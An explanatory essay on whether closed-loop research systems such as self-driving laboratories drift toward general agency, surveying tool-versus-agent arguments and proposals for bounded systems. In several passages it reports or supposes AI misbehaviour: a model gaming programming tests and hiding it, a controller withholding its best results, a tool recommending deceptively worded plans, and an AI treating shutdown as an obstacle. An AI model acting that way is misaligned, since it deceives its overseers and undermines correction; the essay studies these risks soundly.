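# Pressure toward autonomy in closed-loop scientific research systems

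## Closed-loop research systems and what autonomy means in them

In a closed-loop research system, each experimental result helps determine the next experiment without a person having to choose it. If robots and instruments also carry out the experiments, the system is a self-driving laboratory. Many self-driving laboratories work in chemistry and materials science, where the possible recipes far outnumber the experiments anyone could run. Biologists have also built closed-loop systems that experiment on yeast cultures, and a system whose experiments are computer programs needs no laboratory.

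Some people argue that closing the loop favors systems that plan ahead and have wider access to tools and more resources, so that a system built for one scientific job drifts toward general agency. Agency here means the capacity to pursue goals by planning and acting over time. It comes in degrees, and it is general when it works across many kinds of task. Others argue that scientific tasks can stay bounded when people set the goals and review the steps. Much of the dispute depends on what exactly the system decides, which is easiest to see in a small case.

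### One turn of the loop

Suppose a chemist wants the highest yield from a reaction that needs a catalyst. The temperature can vary from 40 to 120 °C, and the loading (the amount of catalyst relative to the starting material) from 0.5 to 5 per cent. There is enough material for twenty experiments. A campaign is one run of the loop toward one stated objective, usually with a fixed budget, which here is the twenty experiments. The campaign limits are the objective, methods, samples and budget that the chemist approves beforehand.

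Each turn of the loop has four steps: design, make, test and analyse. In the design step, the system picks 80 °C and 2 per cent. In the make step, a robot weighs out the ingredients and heats them. In the test step, an instrument records a trace of what is in the flask, and in the analyse step, software converts the trace into a yield, say 54 per cent. The next design step uses this result along with the earlier ones.

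The controller is whatever chooses the next experiment, and its action set is everything it can do. Here the action set is two numbers. A fixed script would move to the next point on a grid the chemist drew up in advance, perhaps 80 °C and 3 per cent, regardless of the yield. Because the result doesn't affect the next choice, the loop isn't closed, even if nobody is in the room. A Bayesian optimiser would use all the yields so far to estimate which untried combination is most worth running. A person might look at the trace, notice a second peak that grows with heat, suspect that the product is breaking down, and try 70 °C. She might also decide that the solvent is wrong and drop the plan.

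A language-model agent (a large language model connected to software tools) could do some of each. It might read the trace, search the literature for a similar reaction, write the code that runs the robot, and choose 70 °C for the same reason as the chemist. However capable the model is, whether it can change the solvent depends on what the chemist has connected it to.

### Bayesian optimisation

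Bayesian optimisation uses a statistical model of the results so far to choose each experiment. In the catalyst campaign, the model fits a smooth surface to the measured yields, which gives a predicted yield for every combination of temperature and loading. It also gives an uncertainty for each prediction, which is small near measured points and large far from them. A scoring rule called an acquisition function combines the prediction and uncertainty into one number, and the controller runs whichever experiment scores highest. The new result updates the model, and the scoring starts again.

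One common rule is

score = μ + κσ

where μ is the predicted yield, σ is the uncertainty, and κ is a setting that fixes how much credit an option gets for being unknown. Say the best yield after six experiments is 61 per cent. The model predicts 63 ± 2 for a point close to the current best and 55 ± 12 for a hot, heavily loaded corner that nobody has tried. With κ at 1 the corner wins, 67 to 65, and the controller explores. With κ at 0.5 the nearby point wins, 64 to 61. Another rule, expected improvement, scores an option by the average amount by which it would beat the best yield so far, counting any failure to beat it as zero. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the same figures give about 2.2 points for the nearby point and 2.4 for the corner, so this rule narrowly prefers the gamble.

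*Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey that uses gels, polymers and similar materials as its test case, treats the method as a natural starting point wherever experiments are costly and mostly independent of one another. The method is harder to apply in real laboratories, where some mixtures are too thick to pipette, noise differs from one region to the next, and the controller has to choose experiments in batches. Both rules above are also myopic, meaning that they pick what looks best for the next step alone. A non-myopic controller considers the whole remaining budget, which Chen and colleagues expect to matter when an experiment is itself a chain of dependent steps.

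### Automation and autonomy

*Integrating autonomy into automated research platforms* (Canty, Koscher and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes automation from autonomy, two words that laboratory papers often use interchangeably. Automation makes a process happen without human intervention. Autonomy uses feedback and adaptive decisions to give a system "agency over the manner of its actions". In practice, people write exact instructions for an automated system and goals for an autonomous one.

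A system can be automated without being autonomous, and autonomous with little automation. A robot running a fixed script is fully automated but has no autonomy, because the script leaves nothing to decide. If an optimiser instead displays its choice on a screen for a student to mix by hand, the system has lost most of its automation but still chooses every experiment. Canty and colleagues write that an autonomous platform can have human agents.

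Canty and colleagues' own platform searches for small dye-like molecules. A central controller issues high-level directives, and four computer agents, each in charge of some equipment, translate these into hardware commands. The agents can alter the workflow, for instance by adding an isolation step for every reaction that worked. This makes the system less transparent, because the finished workflow can differ substantially from the one the designer proposed. The target properties for the molecules, however, are set outside the loop. Canty and colleagues also count much simpler functions as autonomy, even a process controller returning a temperature to its set point. The word "autonomous" in a laboratory paper's title is therefore weak evidence of general agency.

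### Levels of laboratory autonomy

Car engineers grade self-driving vehicles from level 0 to level 5, and *Autonomous laboratories for accelerated materials discovery* (Hung, Yager and colleagues, 2024) adapts this scale to laboratories. It divides the work into physical execution, data analysis, data interpretation, decision-making, and communication between the steps. Each level requires a minimum degree of automation in all five, so the least automated one determines the laboratory's level.

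Level 0 (L0) is a laboratory without automation. An example of L1 is a project to make and characterise an oxide that AI had predicted. People did the experimental work, except for X-ray measurements at varying temperatures, which one instrument took automatically. An example of L2 is a study that optimised how to charge batteries. Software did all the analysis, interpretation and decision-making, but people still put the cells into the machine, started and stopped the cycling, and judged when the experiment was over. An example of L3 is a test stand that runs an entire workflow while people top up the electrolytes. At L4 and at L5, which is full autonomy, people step in only when necessary, which requires automated interpretation and decisions that the laboratory trusts. In 2024 most discovery laboratories were between L0 and L2, with a few entering L3.

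The scale does not measure how broad the research is. Hung and colleagues apply it both to whole discovery programmes and to small processes within them, so a laboratory could in principle reach L5 even if its controller adjusted only two settings.

The levels draw on a spring 2023 survey of 102 respondents in materials research. Efficiency was by far their leading motive for automating. Of those who named the slowest step in their work, 64 per cent wanted it automated. Only 26 per cent were comfortable with full automation. The rest wanted to keep certain tasks for people, mainly forming hypotheses and setting objectives, interpreting data, designing experiments, and intervening during complicated experiments. One respondent's reason was that working through data step by step reveals irregularities that the processed dataset hides. More surprisingly, many also preferred to leave unsafe tasks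 to people, because robots and humans usually share a room and a robot may not recognise a hazard. Self-described experts in automation worried less about trusting it than non-experts did.

The sample was small, with 54 experimentalists answering the question about which tasks to keep. Hung and colleagues recruited by email and social media, so it may also lean toward people already interested. The survey predates most language-model agents in laboratories. It does show that many researchers had a considered preference for partial automation, and that they most wanted to keep the choice of goals for themselves.

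### From Adam to language-model agents

The usual starting point is Adam, a "robot scientist" that formed hypotheses about the functions of yeast genes and tested them by growing yeast strains. Its builders described it in *The Automation of Science* (2009) and confirmed its conclusions by hand. Adam could run hundreds of experiments a day. *An Integrated Laboratory Robotic System for Autonomous Discovery of Gene Function* (2010) calls it the first machine, as far as its makers knew, to discover new scientific knowledge autonomously. But according to the University of Cambridge's *Rusty C3PO*, biologists helped to build the logical model of yeast metabolism that Adam reasoned from and designed the basic format of its experiments.

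The next landmark was a free-roaming chemistry robot, described in 2020 by Burger, Maffettone and Gusev in *A mobile robotic chemist*. It ran 688 experiments in eight days, using Bayesian optimisation over ten variables, and found catalyst mixtures six times as active as the initial ones. *An all-round AI-Chemist with a scientific mind* points out that the search drew on no existing chemical knowledge, theory or physical model. Adam, though eleven years older, used more knowledge of its subject.

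A-Lab, at Berkeley, was given more prior knowledge. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) gave it 57 target compounds to make as powders. For each target, software trained on published syntheses proposed up to five recipes. Robots mixed and heated the ingredients, and an X-ray instrument measured the product. If no recipe gave a yield above 50%, a second algorithm chose new ingredients using computed reaction energies and the intermediates seen in earlier failures. In 17 days A-Lab tried 353 recipes and made 36 of the 57 compounds. The recipes based on published syntheses produced 30 of these, and the second algorithm added six.

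A-Lab's failures are at least as relevant to the question of drift. Slow reactions prevented it from making 11 of the 17 targets it missed. Standard remedies exist, such as regrinding the powder or heating it for longer, but the algorithm's action set did not include them. Szymanski and colleagues reground samples themselves, reheated them at higher temperatures, and obtained two more compounds.

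The original article used the phrase "novel materials" in its title and reported 41 successes from 58 targets. Other scientists questioned whether the compounds were new and whether they had been identified correctly. In January 2026 Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explained in *Author Correction* that "novel" had meant new to the platform and not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. Reanalysis by hand confirmed 36 of the remaining 40 successes and left four inconclusive. The robots had worked properly, and the weak point was the analysis of the results. Weak analysis matters more in a closed loop than elsewhere because A-Lab's interpretation of the X-ray pattern also determined whether it kept searching.

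Language models entered the loop in 2023 with Coscientist, described in *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*. According to *AI in drug design*, systems of this type take instructions in ordinary English, use tools such as web search and write code for laboratory equipment, and Coscientist used its experimental results to improve reaction conditions. Enough similar systems followed for *Molecular LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) to propose its own scale of autonomy. The scale runs from fixed workflows, through agents that iterate on a computer and agents that respond to physical experiments, to agents that set a scientific agenda. Zhuang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embodied Science* that language models have made laboratory workflows more flexible, but that the reasoning remains episodic and confined to the task in hand.

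### Three senses of drift

Drift means movement toward general agency, and people use the term for three different changes: a controller gets wider authority, a more general controller replaces a narrower one, or the controller acquires goals that reach beyond the task. The catalyst campaign shows that these changes can occur separately. They can look like a single trend because Coscientist had both a more general controller and a more varied set of tools than the mobile robotic chemist.

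A system's authority can increase while its model and objective stay the same. If the chemist keeps the same Bayesian optimiser but lets it order more catalyst whenever stock runs low, without her approval, its action set now includes spending money. The statistical model is no more capable, and the objective is still yield.

Or she replaces the optimiser with a language model that can also write software and plan a holiday, but lets it control only the two dials. The new controller is far more general than the old one but has no more authority.

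Goals beyond the task are harder to picture without the other two, but a narrow controller could have them. If the laboratory trained a small program over hundreds of catalyst campaigns and carelessly rewarded it for how often managers approved a follow-up campaign, the program might learn to hold back its best conditions and deliver steady, modest gains. It would still only set temperature and loading, and would be useless at any other job, but it would be pursuing a goal outside the campaign that the chemist approved.

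Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, make similar distinctions for AI agents in general. They note that "more agentic" can refer to a stronger model, richer software around it, a longer-lived task or access to a more consequential environment, and that none of these implies the others. A model's reasoning ability, for example, does not determine how much authority it has to act. Their scheme closely fits the first two senses of drift but fits the third less well, because the nearest item, a longer-lived task, may simply be a long task that somebody assigned.

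The same caution applies to the top level of Li and colleagues' ladder. A laboratory that lets an agent decide which reaction to study next has widened the agent's authority, but that isn't evidence that the agent has goals beyond the task. Such evidence would have to include experiments that poorly suit the assigned question but serve a purpose nobody requested.

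## The case that closed loops push research systems toward general agency

The argument predates language-model laboratories. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay Gwern first published in 2016, distinguishes a tool AI, which works out an answer and leaves a person to act on it, from an agent AI, which acts for itself. Gwern was replying to Holden Karnofsky, who had proposed that advanced AI could remain a tool like Google Maps. In one example from research, a tool AI predicts which chemical structures will make useful drugs, and doctors run the trials.

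Gwern doubts that such arrangements will last, because agents are worth more money and end up more intelligent. The title uses "want" loosely, since the pressure falls mostly on the people who build and buy these systems and doesn't depend on the software having desires.

### The economic argument

Because people are slow, a human overseer can limit how fast a system runs. If the overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading algorithm's decisions, improving the algorithm can at most double the speed of the whole process. As the software improves, the firm gains more by removing the person, and at some point this may be worthwhile even if the replacement is worse in other respects.

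Gwern's most instructive case is advanced chess, in which people play with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players chose among the suggestions of several programs. By about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, were increasingly deciding games, and the human contribution has since shrunk largely to preparing openings. But chess suits the argument unusually well because the rules determine who won, whereas a laboratory first has to establish whether a result is real, which was A-Lab's weak point.

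Gwern also makes the simpler point that people want outcomes more than advice. Drivers want to reach their destination, and a chemist wants a working catalyst more than a ranked list of candidates. Gwern concedes that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the shift to agents, but buyers differ and some will choose agents. A later forum post, *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, goes further and claims that question-answering systems will inevitably be turned into agents.

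### The argument from intelligence

Gwern also argues that a system learns more if it can choose its own data and tools and decide how long to compute.

Suppose a material melts at an unknown temperature between 0 and 1,000 °C, and each measurement shows only whether a sample has melted. A plan fixed in advance needs about 1,000 measurements to find the melting point to within one degree. A controller that reads each result can start at 500 °C and halve the remaining range with each measurement, so it needs only ten. In general, the number of measurements needed to reach an error of ε is proportional to 1/ε for the fixed plan and to log(1/ε) for the adaptive one. Gwern's essay cites a gain of this size for a toy problem and smaller gains elsewhere, such as adaptive statistical designs that can beat an even allocation of measurements by 50 per cent or more.

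Sometimes a system that can't act has almost nothing to learn from. A dataset of random robot-arm movements may not contain a single successful grip, whereas a robot that tries, fails and adjusts can gradually learn to grip. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict the moves in human games, but it had to play against itself to get from professional to superhuman play.

David Silver, one of AlphaGo's main developers, and Richard Sutton say that in mathematics, coding and science the knowledge extracted from human data "is rapidly approaching a limit" (quoted in Crouse, *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*, 2025). Periodic Labs, a company building AI scientists, has based part of its business plan on this view. It expects its autonomous laboratories to supply data that "exists nowhere else", including results from the failed experiments that scientists seldom publish (launch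 statement, quoted in Marginal Revolution, *AI Scientists in the Lab*, 2025).

These arguments make a good case for closing the loop but a much weaker one for general agency, because Gwern counts even very small choices as actions, such as a neural network choosing which part of an image to examine or a Bayesian optimiser choosing settings. In the melting-point example, a controller with one dial already gets the whole benefit. The case for a general agent also requires showing that widening the range of actions further keeps helping, and Gwern offers a short proof of this.

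### The superset proof

Gwern calls it trivial to prove that an agent can always match or exceed a tool. An agent can decline to act and simply report an answer, as a tool would, so it can match the tool when acting doesn't help and do better when it does.

In symbols, let T be the set of strategies open to the tool, G the set open to the agent, and V(s) the expected result of a strategy s. Every strategy in T is also in G, so

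max V(s) over G ≥ max V(s) over T

The inequality is correct and holds whenever an action set grows. If the chemist in the catalyst campaign also lets the controller change the solvent, the best possible campaign can't get worse, since the controller could leave the solvent alone.

But the inequality does not give the size of the gain, which may be zero. If the best yield in the original solvent is 78 per cent, the wider search might reach 90 per cent or stay at 78. The chemist can't tell from the proof whether the improvement would pay for a robot that handles solvents.

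The proof also compares the best strategies available, whereas a real controller has to find a good one in a limited number of experiments. Gwern explicitly assumes that the agent has enough data to learn to stop acting where action doesn't help, and a long enough horizon to benefit from exploring. Twenty experiments may not provide either. With five temperatures and four loadings, the chemist can try every combination in twenty experiments. Adding a choice of five solvents raises the number of combinations to 100, so the same twenty experiments cover only a fifth of them. If the solvent makes no difference, the controller has wasted some of its experiments finding that out.

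The proof leaves out the person using the tool. A laboratory usually compares an agent with a tool that a chemist is using, and the chemist may have options that the agent lacks. A-Lab's builders, for example, reground samples themselves, which the agent could not do.

Language-model agents are poor at knowing when not to act. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, such as a missing instruction or a broken tool, which makes it right to act in one and wrong to act in the other. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore gets no pairs right.

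The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5 per cent of the pairs right. On average, the models passed 81 per cent of the tasks that called for action and 59 per cent of those that called for restraint. A model that completed an action task was, if anything, slightly less likely to hold back on the paired restraint task. Several models cancelled a flight before they noticed that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. A laboratory agent with the same habit might use up the last of a sample before noticing a fault in the protocol.

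These were mostly office and consumer tasks, and the models date from spring 2026 or earlier. The weakness doesn't look permanent, since newer Claude and Gemini models had improved mainly in restraint. Still, an agent with this weakness can do worse than a tool, even if the best possible agent would do better.

Access to tools can lower performance in the same way. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) gave six frontier models arithmetic word problems with and without tools. On problems that a model usually solved unaided, average accuracy fell from 93 to 86 per cent when tools were available. On problems that it usually failed, accuracy rose from 16 to 46 per cent. Sorting problems by the unaided score probably exaggerates both changes, because some of those scores reflect good or bad luck that is unlikely to repeat. But research consists largely of hard problems,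 so the gain on problems that models usually failed is more relevant, and it supports Gwern's argument.

Training can also reduce tool overuse. Zeng and colleagues found that rewarding only correct answers encouraged overuse, while also rewarding efficient tool use cut unnecessary calls by more than 60 per cent in two smaller models without reducing accuracy. Instructions alone are less selective. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) found that prompts discouraging tool use also suppressed calls that hard tasks needed.

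### Armstrong's argument

In Gwern's essay, buyers and builders create the pressure toward agency. Stuart Armstrong's post *Tools want to become agents* describes a route to agency that starts with the tool's own answers.

Armstrong argues that when someone asks a tool AI for the best plan to achieve a goal, the best plan for almost any goal will be "turn me into an agent AI with that goal". The best plans use the available resources most effectively, and the AI itself may be the most capable resource its owner has. The smarter the AI, the better this plan becomes. The plan might also be less explicit, such as a complicated scheme that turns the AI into an agent as a side effect, or an arrangement in which people constantly consult the tool and follow its advice, effectively making it an agent.

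A commenter objected that this argument is circular, because a system that can plan its own conversion into an agent must already be one. The reply was that the tool could simply be ranking thousands of plans by quality, and the top one could happen to be "use this piece of software as an agent". That process doesn't require the software to have a preference about which plan its owner picks.

The reply works, and another exchange in the discussion extends it to deception. Suppose the tool ranks plans by their chance of success if someone implements them. One plan is openly a request for resources and agency. Another has the same content but is described as a way to give everyone a hug and a pony. People would stop the first plan partway through, so the second scores higher, and the tool recommends a lie without intending to deceive. This requires the tool to predict how people will react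 to the wording of its proposals, and to score plans without considering whether people would approve if they understood them.

One critic also argued that an agent is useful only for open-ended goals, and that a request for a driving route is not open-ended. Defenders answered that Google's engineers had narrowed the search by hand, and that narrowing it safely is the hard part.

In a laboratory, how far the argument applies depends on what kinds of plan the system can propose. The catalyst optimiser only ranks pairs of temperature and loading values, so it cannot request access to the purchasing account. A language model that the chemist asks "how can we get a higher yield?" could well propose that she let it order solvents and run experiments overnight, and this might be good advice. She would still have to agree, so whether the model gains wider authority depends on her judgement of the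 proposal.

### The argument as five claims about laboratories

Applied to closed-loop research, the whole case comes to five claims:

1. Choosing experiments well rewards planning ahead.
2. A fixed scientific goal rewards more tools, access and resources.
3. General agents handle both better than specialised optimisers do.
4. Human review becomes the bottleneck, and laboratories remove it.
5. The resulting systems pursue goals beyond the experiment.

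The first claim rests on the fact that an experiment can be worth running even if its result isn't useful in itself. The catalyst controller might spend two of its twenty experiments repeating an earlier recipe to learn how much the yield varies by chance. Neither repeat is likely to improve the best yield, but both help the controller make better-informed choices later. If the claim is true, successful controllers will have more agency, in the sense of planning over time. They won't necessarily be more general, because a controller can plan twenty experiments ahead and still only set two dials. The claim supports a drift toward more general controllers only if skill at planning carries over to other work.

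Claim 2 would establish pressure toward wider authority. The superset proof is its simplest support, and A-Lab's missing regrinding step is a practical illustration. Periodic Labs says that its laboratories give its AI scientists "the tools to act". *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that when many such systems are at work, large-scale discovery becomes mainly a problem of coordinating agents' use of scarce resources. Formal results on power-seeking are attempts to make the claim precise. Even so, a system that would do better with more equipment may not try to get it, and often a person notices the shortage and buys the equipment. If the system does try, the equipment has become an instrumental goal, something it pursues because it helps with other goals.

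Claim 3 would establish the case for a more general controller. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes AI as "a virtual biologist who performs all the tasks biologists do" rather than a way to analyse data. Such a system would design experiments, run them through robots or human assistants, and invent new methods. Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a tool or technique such as CRISPR gene editing, drives more than half of the progress in biology. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could repurpose it. An optimiser that adjusts the settings of an existing method would not make that connection.

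*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that current agents' shortcomings are inherent in how developers train and deploy them, partly because the training text lacks tacit knowledge and records of failure. Periodic Labs hopes to produce such records of failure. The paper also notes that the US Department of Energy and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency are funding autonomous AI researchers. Laboratories may therefore adopt general agents before anyone has shown that these agents work better.

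Claim 4 applies Gwern's economic argument to the laboratory. It too would establish wider authority, because removing a review lets the same controller do more by itself. In *Agentic Discovery*, Pauloski, Chard and Foster (2025) describe a system that finds thousands of stable candidate materials for carbon capture per hour. People still read the literature, improve the simulations and synthesise the candidates, which wastes much of the system's speed. Pauloski and colleagues predict that cooperating agents "will augment, and often replace, humans in the loop". But they want scientists to keep responsibility for long-term objectives and for validating findings, which falls well short of removing review.

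Human review may also happen later. Natasha Latysheva, a computational biologist quoted in Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines*, expects scientists to start the day by reviewing what their agents ran overnight. By then the experiments have already used up their materials, so the review can only change what the agents do next.

Humans aren't always the bottleneck in research. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (2026) argues that the physical experiment now sets the pace in slow, high-value science, and Amodei points out that processes in cells and animals take a fixed amount of time. When an experiment takes a week, a laboratory gains little by skipping an hour of human review.

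The fullest argument for claim 5, which concerns goals beyond the task, is Nate Soares's *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). Soares uses "wants" in a behaviourist sense, without making any claim about feelings. A system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. He argues that long projects in a messy world keep running into surprises, so a system that completes them must keep returning to its target, which is wanting in his sense. In a laboratory, this might mean finding another route to a compound after a supplier fails, a furnace breaks and the first three recipes produce the wrong phase.

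The argument so far is compatible with a system that pursues only the goal the chemist assigned. Soares therefore adds a second claim, for which he says he offers "even less argument", that a system may pursue a different target from the one its developers trained it on. He compares this to evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but produced people who want good meals and admiring friends, and who invented birth control. He argues that if an AI's goals diverge in the same way, it will treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

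The case has since gained some evidence. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online material for the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them more driven. One of its examples is Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected answers without solving the problem and, according to users, sometimes hid that it had done so. This was not what people wanted, but the system's behavior was still aimed at passing the tests it had been set, so the example does not show a goal beyond the task.

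A later reviewer of Soares's post accepted the link between long tasks and persistence but listed several ways to avoid the problem. A system could also want to act with integrity, strongly enough to override its other goals when they conflict. It might be persistent without resisting people. Or developers could decline to build systems that pursue long-term goals on their own.

The fifth claim does not follow from the first four. All four could be true of the catalyst campaign if the chemist replaced her optimiser with a language model that plans all twenty experiments together, buys its own solvents and needs nobody's approval. The model might still have the yield as its only goal and stop after the twentieth experiment. Getting to the fifth claim requires a further premise about how training forms goals, which Soares's second claim is meant to supply. The fifth claim could also be true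 without the others, since careless training could give a two-dial controller a goal that nobody intended. With that goal, the controller could spoil a campaign, while the language model could also spend the laboratory's money pursuing it.

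## The case that research loops can stay bounded

People who think research loops can stay bounded can accept that feedback helps and that extra options can improve a result. They argue that a laboratory can get most of the benefit without giving one system lasting goals and wide authority. They draw the boundary in different places. Karnofsky drew it between working out an action and taking it, while Eric Drexler put limits on each task. Yoshua Bengio wants the part that makes predictions to have no goals, and a recent proposal for biology laboratories bounds the whole control loop.

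### Advice without action

Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the tool argument in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, which worked on the risks of advanced AI. *Tools versus agents* quotes his definitions, in which both a tool and an agent first calculate which action A would maximise some quantity P, given a dataset D. The agent then carries out A, while the tool gives a person a readable summary of what A is, which intermediate outcomes it would probably cause, and which other actions score well on P.

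In the catalyst campaign, P is the yield and D is the results so far. A tool might tell the chemist that 85 °C should give 66 per cent and that 70 °C should give 64 per cent with fewer by-products. She may prefer 70 °C because she has to purify the product afterwards, and P doesn't measure how hard that is. According to *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, Karnofsky thought that a tool version of artificial general intelligence was possible and "ought to be our default picture".

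The arrangement works only if the person can judge the plan. Asked to prevent human suffering, a tool might list killing everyone alongside curing all diseases, and anyone would know to reject the first. A synthesis with a hundred steps is harder to judge, and a chemist reviewing it may see only a summary. Gwern lists manipulative answers among the standard problems with oracles, AIs that only answer questions.

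Karnofsky answered that an oracle, as the Singularity Institute described it, is an AI that has its own goal and that people try to confine. A tool has no goal that a misleading answer could serve. But the tool in the hug-and-pony example recommended a lie without having such a goal, because its scoring rule took people's reactions into account.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposes to fix this by scoring advice on the results it would have if people followed it. Suppose a tool could offer a chemist either of two proposals. The first would bring the yield to 90 per cent, and she has a 30 per cent chance of accepting it. The second would bring the yield to 80 per cent, and she has a 90 per cent chance of accepting it. If a refusal counts as zero, the expected scores are 27 and 72, so the second proposal wins, and more persuasive wording could raise either score. If the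 tool scores each proposal as though she had carried it out, the first wins and the wording makes no difference. Drexler concedes that competition may still favour systems whose messages are appealing for the wrong reasons.

Tools are possible, as a chatbot that drafts a protocol for a chemist to run shows. Karnofsky's prediction that they would be the default has held up less well. By 2023, one reader commenting on it credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing generative AI, but thought Gwern was winning because companies were turning the same models into agents as fast as they could.

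### Prediction on fixed data

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, argued in reply to Gwern's essay that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict static data, and that an agent is a specialised use of the result. He did not dispute that agents are useful or that people will build them, and he did not argue that humans must always stay in the loop.

This is partly because training a large model can take trillions of small adjustments, and a developer can't make that many if the model has to act and wait for a reward each time. Barak described GPT-3.5 as an "intelligence forklift", a text predictor that took 99.9 per cent of the computation, plus a light adapter that made it a useful chatbot. In a laboratory, a language-model controller would likewise already know most of the chemistry it used and would learn rather little from acting.

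That estimate dates from the GPT-3.5 period, and developers have since put much more computation into reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Silver and Sutton's claim that human data is running out also counts against Barak's argument, although new laboratory data could be used to train either a predictor or an agent.

A critic in the same discussion raised the more awkward objection that a predictor is very easy to turn into an agent and that competition encourages people to do so. The adapter might take only a thousandth of the computation. Barak agreed that developers can build agents this way, but maintained that separating intelligence from agency still changes which safety problems arise and which solutions are available. He did not claim that it solves those problems. His argument makes it plausible that laboratories could build a capable system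 that is not an agent, but it gives them little reason to avoid turning that system into one.

### Research as a collection of services

Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed viewing advanced AI as many services rather than a single mind. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Research fits this model because it already consists of separate jobs. In his talk *Reframing Superintelligence* (EA Global, 2018), Drexler described research and development as a set of relatively narrow technical tasks to automate. Together, the services could perform almost any task, including developing new services, without any single agent holding a lasting goal.

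The chemist could divide her campaign this way. A literature service returns ten candidate solvents and stops. An optimiser gets twenty experiments in the solvent she picks, and it can be excellent at its job and still gain nothing from a twenty-first. Another service converts traces into yields, and a fourth looks for signs that the product is breaking down. If the results are disappointing, she opens a new campaign with its own budget.

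This is also Drexler's answer to the argument about instrumental goals. Many goals make extra resources useful, but a goal with tight limits on time and resources may not. Strong optimisation can even reduce resource use. Suppose the chemist's objective subtracts one point of yield for every experiment. After fourteen experiments, a good optimiser might estimate that another would add 0.4 points on average, less than the one-point penalty, and stop. A worse optimiser might continue and waste her catalyst.

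Many readers took the report to mean that developers would train a separate model for each task, but the general language models that followed could each do many tasks. Drexler had already argued that a system can know a great deal about the world and still do one bounded job, as a translation program does. He later added that a single general model can provide many services, with further training or instructions adapting it to each role.

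The answer works, but with a language model the boundary may well depend on permissions and instructions rather than a lack of ability. A two-dial optimiser has no way to order solvents, while a language model in the same role may be able to order them if nothing forbids it. Drexler has since acknowledged that language models may make general agents easier to develop than he had thought, and that people will probably build them even though services reduce their value.

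Drexler allows that services in combination can develop instrumental goals as "tropisms", system-level tendencies that are more like a plant's growth toward light than an intention. A laboratory that renews whichever services led to the most publications might, after a few years, have services that together use far more instrument time, though no service had that goal. Drexler lists the conditions for avoiding emergent agent-like behavior as a subject for further study.

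His main safeguard is that people keep the strategic decisions, and he argues that competition gives them little incentive to give those up. He distinguishes taking part in the work from guiding it and monitoring it. If a chemist stops approving each flask, her experiments may run much faster. If she also stops choosing which reaction to study, she saves perhaps an afternoon a month but loses control of what the laboratory is for. This argument is persuasive where strategic choices are rare and easy to recognise, but weaker in exploratory research, where one odd result can change the direction of a project.

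### A scientist without goals

Drexler's services can be agents if their tasks are bounded. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that is not an agent. They say agency rests on intelligence, affordances (the ability to act in the world), and goal-directedness. Their design keeps the intelligence, restricts the system's actions to giving probabilities, and aims to remove its goals.

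The system's world model generates theories about what causes what and weights them by how simple they are and how well they explain the data. Its inference machine answers questions by averaging over those theories. Suppose yields in the catalyst campaign fall above 90 °C. One theory is that heat destroys the product, and another, with equal weight, is that heat destroys the catalyst. The chemist asks whether the pure product would decompose at 110 °C with no catalyst present. If the first theory implies a 90 per cent chance and the second 10 per cent, the answer is 50 per cent. A system that had settled on either theory would be much more confident than the evidence allows.

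The same probabilities can be used to design experiments. An experiment is informative if its result is likely to reduce the uncertainty about which theory is right. With two equally likely theories, the uncertainty is one bit. Heating the pure product would remove about 0.53 bits of it on average. Repeating the reaction at 110 °C would remove none, because both theories imply the same low yield.

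Listing every possible experiment is impractical, so Bengio and colleagues would train a generator to propose informative ones more often. During training, which takes place on a computer, the system samples a candidate experiment, a theory and an outcome that the theory makes likely. A network trained on these simulated cases estimates how much each experiment would reveal. People then perform or simulate the proposed experiments, and the theories are updated with the new data. Bengio and colleagues conclude that scientific discovery doesn't need agents trained by reinforcement learning.

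If technicians run whatever the generator proposes, the loop is closed, much as it is when a student mixes by hand what the optimiser chooses. The proposal is therefore an argument that a closed loop can run without a controller that has preferences about what happens in the world. The generator also looks for information about theories rather than for yield, so a chemist who wants a better catalyst would need to add yield as an objective somewhere.

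### Repeated queries and a laboratory

Armstrong's worry about people who constantly consult a tool also applies to the Scientist AI, especially once somebody connects it to a laboratory. Bengio and colleagues accept this. A user could ask the Scientist AI what an agent would do to reach some goal, have other software carry out the answer, feed in the new observations and ask again. They note that a user might do this inadvertently.

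The first proposed defence is that the Scientist AI keeps no memory between queries. This helps against a hidden goal that has to persist from one query to the next, but it is less effective in a laboratory, where the records serve as memory and the loop is designed to feed them back into later queries.

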